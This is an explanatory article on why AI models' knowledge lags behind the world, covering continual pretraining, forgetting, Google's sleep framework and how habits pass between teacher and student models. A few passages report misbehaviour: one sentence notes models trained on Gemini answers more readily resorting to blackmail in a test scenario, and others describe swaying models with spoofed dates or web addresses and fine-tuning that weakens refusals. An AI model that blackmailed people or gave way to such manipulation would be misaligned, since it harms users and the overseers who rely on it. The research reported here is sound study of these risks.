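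The prompt for Fable 5.1 tells Anthropic's model to admit that it doesn't know a fact when it has no real basis for an answer. Release patterns are a real basis for estimating the year, so a model without a date could answer "probably 2026, possibly 2027", explain why and invite a correction. It should drop the estimate as soon as it finds better evidence, such as a recent date in a file or a mention of a product it has never heard of. If the exact day matters, as in a changelog, the model should read the computer's clock or ask.

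### How much to trust a cue

Plasticity helps an animal only while its cue is reliable, and dates and web pages help a model only under the same condition. Hu and colleagues showed how much models depend on such cues by swapping documents' dates or web addresses without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points when correct and outdated pages exchanged dates, and by 23.6 points when correct and false pages exchanged web addresses. Anyone who can make a page look recent and respectable can exploit this dependence.

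Closing the model to new information would bring the old errors back. When a page contradicts its memory, a model can instead consider how likely the fact was to have changed since its cutoff. As an invented example, suppose an office changes hands every five years on average, a capital city moves once in a thousand years, and 5 per cent of pages give a wrong answer that differs from the model's memory. If the memory was right at the cutoff, Bayes' rule gives these results for a page that contradicts it.

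| Fact | Time since cutoff | Chance it has changed | Chance the page is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office holder | 1 month | 2% | 24% |
| Office holder | 11 months | 17% | 79% |
| Capital city | 11 months | 0.1% | 2% |

If a page names a different office holder from the one a model learned in training, the model should believe it when 11 months have passed since its training data ended, but not when only one month has. A model that underestimates how much time has passed will therefore reject true corrections, even if it reasons well about everything else. If a page says that a country's capital city has changed, the model should look for independent confirmation before it changes its answer.

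Stated dates need less scrutiny than surprising pages, but the source still matters when someone could gain from a false date. A user might claim that a confidential report is now public because its release date has passed. Users can't normally edit the system prompt, so the model should check the claim against the date given there, or against a clock the user doesn't control.

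## Does updating the weights remove the lag?

A date in the prompt or a web search can correct an answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can update the weights by training the model again, which shortens the lag. Some lag remains because preparing a release takes months, and because a model that learned from every new text immediately would also learn the errors in those texts. Training on new text can also damage what a model already does well.

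### The age of knowledge between releases

Suppose a developer releases a new model every *T* months, each *D* months after its training cutoff. A model's knowledge is *D* months old at release and *D* + *T* months old when the next one comes out. If people use the model evenly over that time, its knowledge is *D* + *T*/2 months old on average.

| Cutoff to release (*D*) | Time between releases (*T*) | Age of knowledge in use | Average age |
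|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 4 to 10 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 4 to 7 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2 to 8 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | almost none | 4 months | 4 months |

Cutting a month from preparation reduces the average lag by a month, but cutting a month from the interval between releases reduces it by only half a month. Even a developer who released a new model every day would stay *D* months behind, where *D* is the preparation time.

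A new release makes a model line's knowledge more current only if it has a later cutoff. At the end of August 2026, the knowledge of the newest model in Anthropic's Fable line was more than seven months old. Fable 5.1 came out just afterward and cut that age to two months. Fable 5.2 had the same cutoff as Fable 5.1, so it didn't reduce the age.

These figures are lower limits, because the effective cutoff for many subjects is earlier than the stated one and some customers keep using an old snapshot.

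### Why a faster learner can do worse

A developer could replace separate releases with many small updates to one model. In a simple case, the model tracks a single quantity that moves by *k* at each step, and each update closes a fraction *r* of the gap. The lag then settles at *k*/*r*, by the same reasoning as for a population that follows a moving optimum.

This formula alone would favour the largest possible *r*. But the text that a model learns from contains mistakes, jokes, advertising and fashions that soon pass. An update that closes a fraction *r* of the gap also takes in a fraction *r* of whatever is wrong with the latest text. That error fades by the same fraction at each later step, while new errors keep arriving. If the noise has variance σ², the errors together have a variance of *r*σ²/(2 − *r*), or about *r*σ²/2 when *r* is small. The average squared error is therefore:

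error ≈ *k*²/*r*² + *r*σ²/2

The first term falls as *r* grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest when *r*³ = 4*k*²/σ². With *k* = 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, the best *r* is about 0.074.

| *r* | Lag | Squared lag | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| 0.074 | 0.14 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

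The best learner of this kind still lags by about 0.14, or 14 steps' worth of change. If the world moved eight times as fast, the best *r* would be four times as large and the lag would double.

*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) derives a limit of the same form for a standard training method that adjusts a model in steps of size η. The long-run squared error is at most a constant times ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)². Here Δ is how far the best setting moves between steps, and μ is how sharply the error rises around that setting. No choice of η makes this bound zero. The proof assumes a simpler error surface than a language model's, so it supports the form of the trade-off but not specific values for language models.

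The best *r* also depends on the subject. Countries rarely change their capitals, so a model can learn them slowly, but software documentation changes every few months. A model that learns everything at one rate will be too slow for some subjects and too easily misled on others.

A learner can do better by also estimating the trend. It stores a second number, *b*, for how far the target usually moves in a step. Each update moves the learner by *b* plus a fraction *r* of the gap, then adjusts *b* by a smaller fraction *q* of the gap. Under steady change, *b* stops changing only when the gap is zero, and then *b* equals *k*. The systematic lag disappears, although noise still causes errors.

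An unexpected jump brings the lag back. With *r* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.02, a jump of 1 leaves the learner a full unit behind. It catches up after about seven steps, then overshoots by about 0.25 because the jump has raised its estimate of the trend. A language model extrapolates in a similar way if it adds inflation to an old price, but it could not have predicted from trends in 2025 text that US forces would capture Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

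### Continual pretraining with old text

Continual pretraining takes less compute than training from scratch, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. The same weights support many facts and skills, and training on new text adjusts them to reduce the error on that text, regardless of the effect on everything else the model has learned. The usual precaution is replay, which mixes older text into each round of training.

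Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested continual pretraining on 114 monthly collections from Common Crawl, dated from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on each later month in turn, dividing another 330 billion tokens equally among those months. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, using 2.6 times as many tokens in total.

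The next table compares each method with a model trained from scratch on all the months. The figures are differences in log perplexity, so 0.01 means a perplexity about 1 per cent higher, and lower is better. "Smaller steps" means the researchers also reduced the maximum size of the weight adjustments from one month to the next.

| Training method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
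|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new, half old, smaller steps | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| From scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replaying older text, the model predicted the current month best but forgot much of what it had learned from earlier months. When half of the training text was old and the update steps were smaller, it almost equalled the retrained models on earlier months. It beat them on the current month, since the latest retrained model could be two years old. Drawing equally on every month worked poorly for new text. By the end, less than 1 per cent of each round's tokens came from the newest month.

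The best amount of replay differed between subjects. These are the results for the current period in four specialised collections:

| Test text | New text only | Half new, half old | Equal amounts from every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| Stack Overflow answers on programming | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Answers on mathematics | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |

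PyTorch came out in 2016, so replay used part of the training on pages that predate it. NumPy is much older, and a model trained without replay gradually forgot it. Replay protects settled knowledge but slows the learning of whatever changes quickly, which is the problem with using a single learning rate for both.

A model updated every month may still learn some facts long after they became true. Li and colleagues trained models on monthly web crawls and tested them on dated versions of Wikipedia. Performance on a given month's version often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl. They suggest that web crawls may pick up Wikipedia's contents late.

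No continual method beat retraining on every test. On 22 general tasks, the best continual model averaged 50.1 and the model trained from scratch on all the data averaged 50.6. Starting with the 2013 text may explain part of this gap, since a model that started that way and then received all the later months at once reached only 49.9.

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) examined how much replay is worth the computing power it takes. They trained Llama models on one language after another, using 100 billion tokens of each. Enlarging the model was a better use of computing power than replaying a large share of old examples, but a worse one than replaying a small share. Gradient alignment, which favours weight changes that help with old and new examples together, also improved stability.

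### Updating a finished assistant

TiC-LM used models that had only been pretrained. A company that updates its base model would still have to repeat post-training, which is long and expensive. It could instead train the finished assistant on new documents, but the assistant could then forget what it learned in post-training as well as in pretraining.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) describes training four open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on new documents. One set of documents had 5,000 invented news passages that contradicted what the models had learned, and another came from biomedicine. Ordinary training on documents lowered Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score by nearly 15 points and its mathematics score by more than 25.

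The skills that had improved most during post-training declined most, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier gain and the later drop. General knowledge and other abilities that came mostly from pretraining hardly changed. Ordinary training on documents seems to make an assistant more like the text predictor it was before post-training.

One remedy uses two copies of the same model. The first has frozen weights and reads the opening of a document before predicting the next sentence. The second predicts that sentence without seeing the opening, and training adjusts it until its probabilities match those of the first. To match them, the second copy has to store what the opening contained. Because both copies start out identical, the training should change little else. The model learned more from the documents this way than through ordinary training, and its scores in instruction-following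 and mathematics fell by less than 5 points.

Another precaution is to leave the original weights alone and add a small module beside them. The most common version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can add two tables, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and multiply them to produce a full-size correction. Training then sets only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Removing the module restores the old model exactly.

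The module's small size also limits how much it can learn. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that LoRA often reduced forgetting but the models learned less from the new documents. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, and that the method suits small updates better than large changes in skill.

### Editing one fact at a time

If only one fact has changed, a developer can try to edit the few weights that matter most to it. Someone must first state the change as a pair, such as a company and the name of its new chief executive. Padmanabhan and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that changes come in this form, because news arrives as documents. A single event can also change thousands of facts, as Vietnam's reform of its provinces did. And an edit may miss related behaviour. For example, changing the year a model stated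 did not change the verb tenses it used.

A model that learns a new fact can also use it in answers where it doesn't belong. *What happens when LLMs learn new things?*, by a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes experiments with 1,320 short texts, ranging from true statements to nonsense. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time and tested it on unrelated prompts. After training on a text about vermilion bananas, for instance, a model might give vermilion as the colour of sand.

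The best predictor of leakage was the probability the model gave the text's keyword before training. The lower that probability, the more often the word turned up elsewhere afterwards. This relationship held for the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. It makes stale priors harder to correct, because a fact that contradicts a model's firm expectation is by definition improbable to the model. The facts that most need updating may therefore be the most likely to leak.

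More encouragingly, the same text caused much less leakage when the researchers put it in the prompt. Leakage also fell when they trained the model on the text but discarded the largest weight changes, and the model still remembered the text.

### Google's sleep framework

On 27 October 2026, Google Research published a post on what it calls the sleep framework, which gives a model regular periods for moving new information into its long-term weights. The framework builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which proposed treating a model as a set of nested learning problems. Some parts of the resulting model update often and others rarely, so it has several values of *r* in the tracking formula.

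*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, June 2026) describes the full method. While the model is "awake", its fast-changing parts absorb new text. During "sleep", which has two stages, it takes in little or no new input. In the first stage, the training program activates unused weights in a slower-changing part and trains the enlarged model to reproduce what the smaller one had learned, so new knowledge does not have to overwrite old. In the second stage, "dreaming", the model writes practice examples for itself, and the program rewards those that improve the model's performance.

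One test measured how well a small model could answer questions about passages it had been trained on, without access to the text. The comparison included SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training examples, as described in MIT's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*.

| Method | Correct after 1 passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
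| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Complete sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on 200 passages taught the model almost nothing it could use in its answers. Both SEAL and the sleep method use practice examples that the model writes itself, and most of the improvement came from these examples.

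In another test, the models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining data, one after the other. With fine-tuning, the models lost at least one of the languages. The version with the most sleep stages translated nearly as well as when it had learned each language alone. Behrouz and colleagues also found that performance fell when they let the slowest part of the memory update more often, which is another example of the drawback of a high *r*.

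These tests show that the method can add knowledge and keep it. They provide less evidence about lag, because the question-answering test used passages from a 2016 collection and measured whether the model learned their contents. It did not measure whether a model stops giving an answer that has become outdated.

Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that the experiments used small open models, and that Google didn't say how much computing a sleep cycle takes or announce any plan to use the method in a product. The article also says that errors are harder to correct after a sleep period. A false fact is easy to replace while it is in temporary memory, but once it is part of the long-term weights, nobody has a reliable way to remove it without damaging other facts.

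### Which changes need new weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is the most direct comparison of ways to update a model. It tested eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Two methods rewrote the model's instructions, four retrained its weights, and two compressed new material into a small module or a temporary adjustment.

To find changed facts, the researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia made between November 2025 and February 2026. They gave the methods 500 facts that had changed from one copy to the next, and separately tested whether the model still knew facts that had stayed the same. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its words matched those of the correct answer.

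Rewriting the model's instructions was the quickest way to add new facts. One such method, GEPA, raised the score on changed facts to 0.24, the highest of all, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A method that trained the model to stay close to its previous version did worse, learning few of the changes while its score on unchanged facts dropped from about 0.30 to 0.15. The best weight update was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which gained up to 6.2 points on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged facts. But even 0.24 is a poor score, so none of the eight methods solved the problem.

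A second test had the opposite result. The model read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report is very weak evidence of which way the price will move. The method that kept the model close to its previous version did best this time, reaching about 62 per cent accuracy on future years, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GRPO and the rewritten instructions got worse because they fit chance patterns in the latest year's data.

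We would expect this from the tracking formula, since fast learning suits a clear, sudden change and cautious learning a faint trend in noisy data. The study used a single small model with reasoning switched off, so its ranking of methods may not carry over to larger models.

Some people in the field doubt that new weights are necessary, and *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out their case. A new employee may need six months to become productive, but a model with a long enough context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) could read a record of all six months before starting work.

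Notes can serve a similar purpose, but they go out of date too. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports on Anthropic experiments, published on 6 November, in which Claude models kept notes while playing the video game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files and one of the badges that mark progress. It had written down details that kept changing, and it spent more and more time tidying them. Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. It mostly recorded things the game would not show it again, such as strategies it had tried.

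In its notes on a later part of the game, Claude placed a building on the wrong side of a mountain. It trusted the note and fell from the same ledge three times. The researchers then had Claude compare its notes with the full log of the session, and it found and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, it reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. Anthropic also calls this review "dreaming", but unlike Google's method, the review changes only the notes.

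Long contexts and notes work best for facts that someone can identify and write down. Notes are much less likely to correct an outdated assumption about prices or professional habits, because it affects answers where nobody thinks to look for it.

### How much do models forget in practice?

Much of the research on catastrophic forgetting reports severe losses. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites experiments in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning continued. In those experiments, models with seven billion parameters lost more than models with one billion.

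The training companies actually do seems less destructive. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of further training. They counted the questions a model answered correctly before the stage and wrongly after it. An average score would hide such losses, since a gain in mathematics can cancel out forgotten history facts.

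They also subtracted the effect of guessing. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent, with 12 per cent of the answers changing from right to wrong and 2 per cent from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for about (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2 per cent, in each direction. Subtracting this from both figures gives 10 per cent forgotten and nothing learned.

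Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10 per cent and moderate if it is between 10 and 20. By that standard, specialised pretraining in code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting, and so did instruction tuning. Training a base model to reason caused little forgetting in most areas and brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less, the reverse of the earlier finding about size.

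One likely reason for the difference is that laboratory studies often train a model on one narrow task after another, while companies mix many kinds of examples. Some of the measured forgetting was also a change in how the model responded. A model specialised in code might answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code, which made the answer hard to extract even though the model still had it.

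The milder results don't show that repeated updating is safe. Harmon and colleagues measured one stage at a time, whereas *Continual Learning in Transition* argues that researchers have to measure forgetting over the whole sequence. If each monthly update erased 5 per cent of the model's remaining earlier knowledge and none of it was restored, about 60 per cent would be left after ten updates. The milder results also had important exceptions, since forgetting was often worst for culture and general knowledge, which include many facts that change over time. *CapTrack* (2026) finds that most studies of forgetting test only a small part of what people need from a model.

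Some forgetting is desirable. AI Engineer's *continual learning* argues that when a policy changes, a model that preserves the old answer has not retained anything useful. Tests of forgetting therefore need updating too, because a test that still marks the old answer as correct will count a successful update as a harmful loss of knowledge.

### Testing every update

According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi argued at Davos that a model with changed weights is a new system, so safety tests of the old one "may not be valid anymore". Machine learning students are taught to keep training and testing separate, and a model that keeps learning after its release breaks that rule.

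An update can cause harm even if it contains nothing dangerous. AI Engineer describes an October 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless examples. Both models then did worse in tests of how they handled harmful requests. Those models are old, and each went through only one update, but results from Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest why the problem could persist. If training on documents weakens what a model learned in post-training, it could also weaken refusals, which models learn at that stage too. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test refusals, so this is an inference.

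Tests of knowledge and skill can't replace tests of safety, since a model may improve at one while getting worse at the other. Developers can also miss a gradual decline if they compare each version only with the previous one. If the refusal rate for dangerous requests fell by half a percentage point with every monthly update, each change would look small, but the rate would be 6 points lower after a year. Developers can catch this drift by comparing every version with the same fixed reference.

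Learning directly from users would bring further risks. Transformer notes that if every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that AI today "relies on static weights to build trust", because what worked yesterday should still work today. A model that learned separately from each customer could behave differently for each, and no single test would cover all the versions.

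Testing time is part of *D*. Suppose a developer updates a model every month and spends six weeks assessing each version, with no other delay. The deployed model's knowledge is then between six and about ten weeks old, and the developer has to assess two versions at once for part of every month. Shorter tests would make the model more current but leave more faults undiscovered. If a fault appears after release, the developer can restore the previous weights, which also restores their older knowledge.

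## How old assumptions pass from one model to the next

A model trained on newer text can still learn old assumptions, because earlier models wrote some of that text. Developers use existing models to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the web pages they collect for pretraining contain more and more model-written text. A page published in August 2026 may therefore repeat the assumptions of a model whose training data ended in January 2025.

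### The same prompts with different teachers

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found date disbelief in Gemini 3 Flash but not in Olmo 3, and also investigated where the disbelief came from. In this June 2026 study, another model checked the reasoning and answer for each of the 800 test prompts. The score was the percentage of responses that expressed doubt that it was 2026.

Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3 differ in their pretraining, their fine-tuning prompts and the answers to those prompts. To find out which difference mattered, the team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts chosen at random from Olmo's training data, once with each of four sets of answers. One set was the original answers in Olmo's data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

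Date disbelief persisted when the model being trained (the student) learned from answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro (the teacher), but not when the answers came from the Olmo data, Kimi or GLM. Since the pretraining and prompts were the same, the answers must have made the difference. The student showed date disbelief less often than its Gemini teacher, so training passed on only part of the habit. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date disbelief rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers.

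### Replacing answers and dropping them

An obvious remedy is to delete the examples that teach the habit. The team found that the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date for 734 of the 10,000 prompts. They then either changed which model answered those prompts or dropped the prompts.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
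| Olmo data | Gemini | Little or none |
| Dropped | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Gemini | Olmo data | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo data | Little or none |

Replacing 7 per cent of the answers removed the habit, but deleting the same 7 per cent did not. Without any examples of how to treat a date, the student apparently learned the habit from the rest of Gemini's answers. Similarly, the model that van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned without any dated examples still settled on a single year. A developer who wants to remove an old assumption may therefore need to add examples of the right behaviour.

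The team also changed the answers to the 2,327 prompts for which an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. This affected date disbelief no more than changing the answers to the same number of randomly chosen prompts. The result is surprising because Gemini often treats a late date as a sign of a simulation.

Other habits passed on differently. Training on almost any group of Gemini answers made models more likely to resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, even when the group covered fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts. Expressions of distress depended much less on which model was the teacher.

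### What might explain the inheritance

The team considered seven explanations for why filtering fails. The experiments count against three: pretraining alone, an unusual set of prompts, and a set of prompts that leaves the right behaviour unclear. If any of these were enough to explain the failure, changing the teacher would not have removed the doubt.

Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme found that a model trained on number sequences written by a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too, but only if the two shared a base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial weights, so the DeepMind team thinks this explanation is unlikely. That argument has since become weaker, because *Slow Decay and Silenced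 Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures.

Two of the remaining explanations fit the results better. The other answers may contain traces of the same doubt too mild for a filter to catch. Or the student may learn from the answers as a whole what kind of assistant would write them, and then behave like that assistant in other ways, including doubting the date. The team could not tell which explanation is right, or which examples, or features of them, pass on the habit despite the filter.

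Other work supports the idea that students copy more than the content of the answers. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that students trained on identical prompts each reasoned at about the same length as their own teacher. The strongest teacher, which scored 27.0 on a test of learning from supplied text, produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. The best student scored 22.8. A developer who picks the most capable model as a teacher may therefore pass on habits that don't suit the student.

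Fine-tuning seems to matter more for such habits in Gemini than the reinforcement learning that follows it. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both scored about the same on tests of refusals, cheating and other safety-related behaviour. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. One reader objected that the result might show only that Google's reinforcement learning does little for safety. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

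In 2025, users in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* reported that Gemini 2 models treated recent dates as mistakes. Gemini 3 has shown the same behavior, which it may have inherited from Gemini 2 or acquired separately.

### Whether a trait grows or fades

An inherited assumption would be more worrying if it grew stronger with each generation. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with seven traits, including superstitious optimism and cynicism about people. They gave a model one of the traits, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the altered model's output, and repeated the process.

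Under supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly held steady or faded, though some lasted at least 20 rounds. In a version that used free-form documents, which is closer to pretraining, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. When a trait did grow, the model's writing usually deteriorated; for example, one model became so optimistic that its answers were mostly lucky emojis.

Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers over the original model's. When they started each round again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. Trait growth is thus a further risk of updating one model continuously, even though doing so would shorten the model's lag.

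Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each new model was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B that learned only from number sequences written by the model before it. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the next generation, then by an average of about 10 per cent per generation, to 21.1 per cent in the tenth. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed a trace of the preference, so testing only a model's answers can miss an inherited trait.

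The exact rates apply only to this experiment. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because much of their output passed the filter, and they trained small added modules (LoRA) instead of all the weights. In another study, the effect disappeared when researchers trained all the weights.

These results make runaway growth of an old assumption unlikely under ordinary fine-tuning. But an assumption can become more outdated without growing stronger, because the world changes while each generation of models passes the assumption to the next.

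### How much of the web models now write

Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages dated from 2019 to 2026. After correcting for errors in AI-text detection, they estimated that by August 2026, 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

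Other estimates differ because they count different things. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* found significant signs of AI authorship on 9 per cent of English-language pages in June 2026, without correcting for detection errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at new websites and classified about 35 per cent of those published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

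A developer's choice of pages affects how much AI-written text reaches a model. Visokay and colleagues found such text on 11.6 per cent of pages from the sites with the most important links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected sites. Favouring well-connected sites would therefore reduce the amount of AI-written text but not remove it.

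Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages on the web were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, but found no significant evidence that factual accuracy had declined as AI text spread. A narrower range of ideas could still slow changes in norms, because a new view starts out as a minority view. *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that models produced a narrower range of arguments than people did, and that asking them for more variety only partly closed the gap.

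### The lock-in hypothesis

People can also carry a model's assumptions into new text by repeating what they read. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could eventually entrench a false belief in a whole population. Suppose a user mentions a hunch to a chatbot, and the next version learns from conversations like that one. When the new version repeats the hunch, the user mistakes it for independent confirmation and becomes more confident, counting the same evidence twice.

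Their mathematical model has *N* − 1 users and one language model, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The users keep making their own noisy observations. The language model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the language model's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. The group settles on a false answer if:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

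With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Above it, the loop multiplies everyone's confidence in every round, while each new observation adds only a fixed amount of evidence. Early errors therefore soon outweigh anything the users observe later.

The threshold is easy to cross only if the weight the language model gives each user stays the same as the number of users grows. If the model averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning users would have to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight in larger groups, and that fact-checking and other independent sources work against lock-in.

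They also simulated the loop with 100 artificial users and an authority that summarised the users' views and reported them back. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics had gathered near one extreme. But the same small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played every user and the authority, and the users were told to trust the authority and were given no new evidence. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but it doesn't show how real people would respond.

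For evidence about real people, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users, collected over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety in these subjects fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward on each of the three dates when a newer version replaced an older one. Among heavy users, all six measures declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

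This is weak evidence for a feedback loop. People may bring different tasks to a new version, and someone who raises fewer topics has not necessarily changed their mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. Roe and colleagues' findings partly support the mechanism, since the traits they studied grew when a model kept learning from preferences. But those preferences were built into the experiment, so it doesn't show that real users would keep rewarding the same views.

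### When the loop would slow a change in norms

Lock-in is an extreme outcome. A milder form of the loop could make models slower to reflect a change in norms without stopping it. Suppose a new model takes a fraction *h* of its norms from the previous model and the rest from people's current, independent views. If those views move by *k* between releases, the gap settles at:

lag = *hk* / (1 − *h*)

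This is the same moving-optimum calculation, with measurements taken just after each release. The next table uses invented shares and assumes that a model's norms are the average of those in its training text.

| Text written by the previous model | Human text that repeats its views | Total inherited (*h*) | Lag, as a multiple of *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 30% | 44% | 0.79 |
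| None | 30% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 60% | 30% | 72% | 2.57 |

In the third row, the developer has removed all the model-written text, but some lag remains because people have adopted the model's views. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) makes this point about the usual advice to gather fresh human text. The people who write that text may no longer form their judgements independently of earlier models. The paper also stresses that nobody yet knows how often people act on a model's advice without checking it.

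The loop should be strongest when many people rely on one model, and on subjects they rarely write about without its help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about language. In its mathematical model, whether writers converge on one norm depends on whether they share a language model or each have a personalised one, and on whether their writing feeds back into it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that varied prompts, models from different cultures and distrust of algorithms could weaken the effect.

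Outdated facts are less likely than outdated norms to pass from one model to the next, because events keep producing new evidence. After an election, official results and news reports identify the winner regardless of what earlier models wrote. A change in manners or morals leaves fewer such records. People and models together shape the conditions to which the next models adapt, and this loop can also speed up change. A developer that revises its written rules can present a new norm to millions of users at once.

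### Fresh text and checked data

Early research on model-written training data focused on a different danger, model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose information about the original data. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2024. The worst results came from experiments that replaced human text with model output in every round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if a model trains only on synthetic data, but that keeping and adding to a store of real data reduces the problem.

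Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic text is safe to train on. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical result in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. It also reports the objection that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures.

Keeping old human text protects a model against collapse, but it can increase lag, because that text contains old norms. To reduce lag, a developer needs recent text from people whose views do not come from an earlier model, and has to weight it heavily enough to offset the older text.

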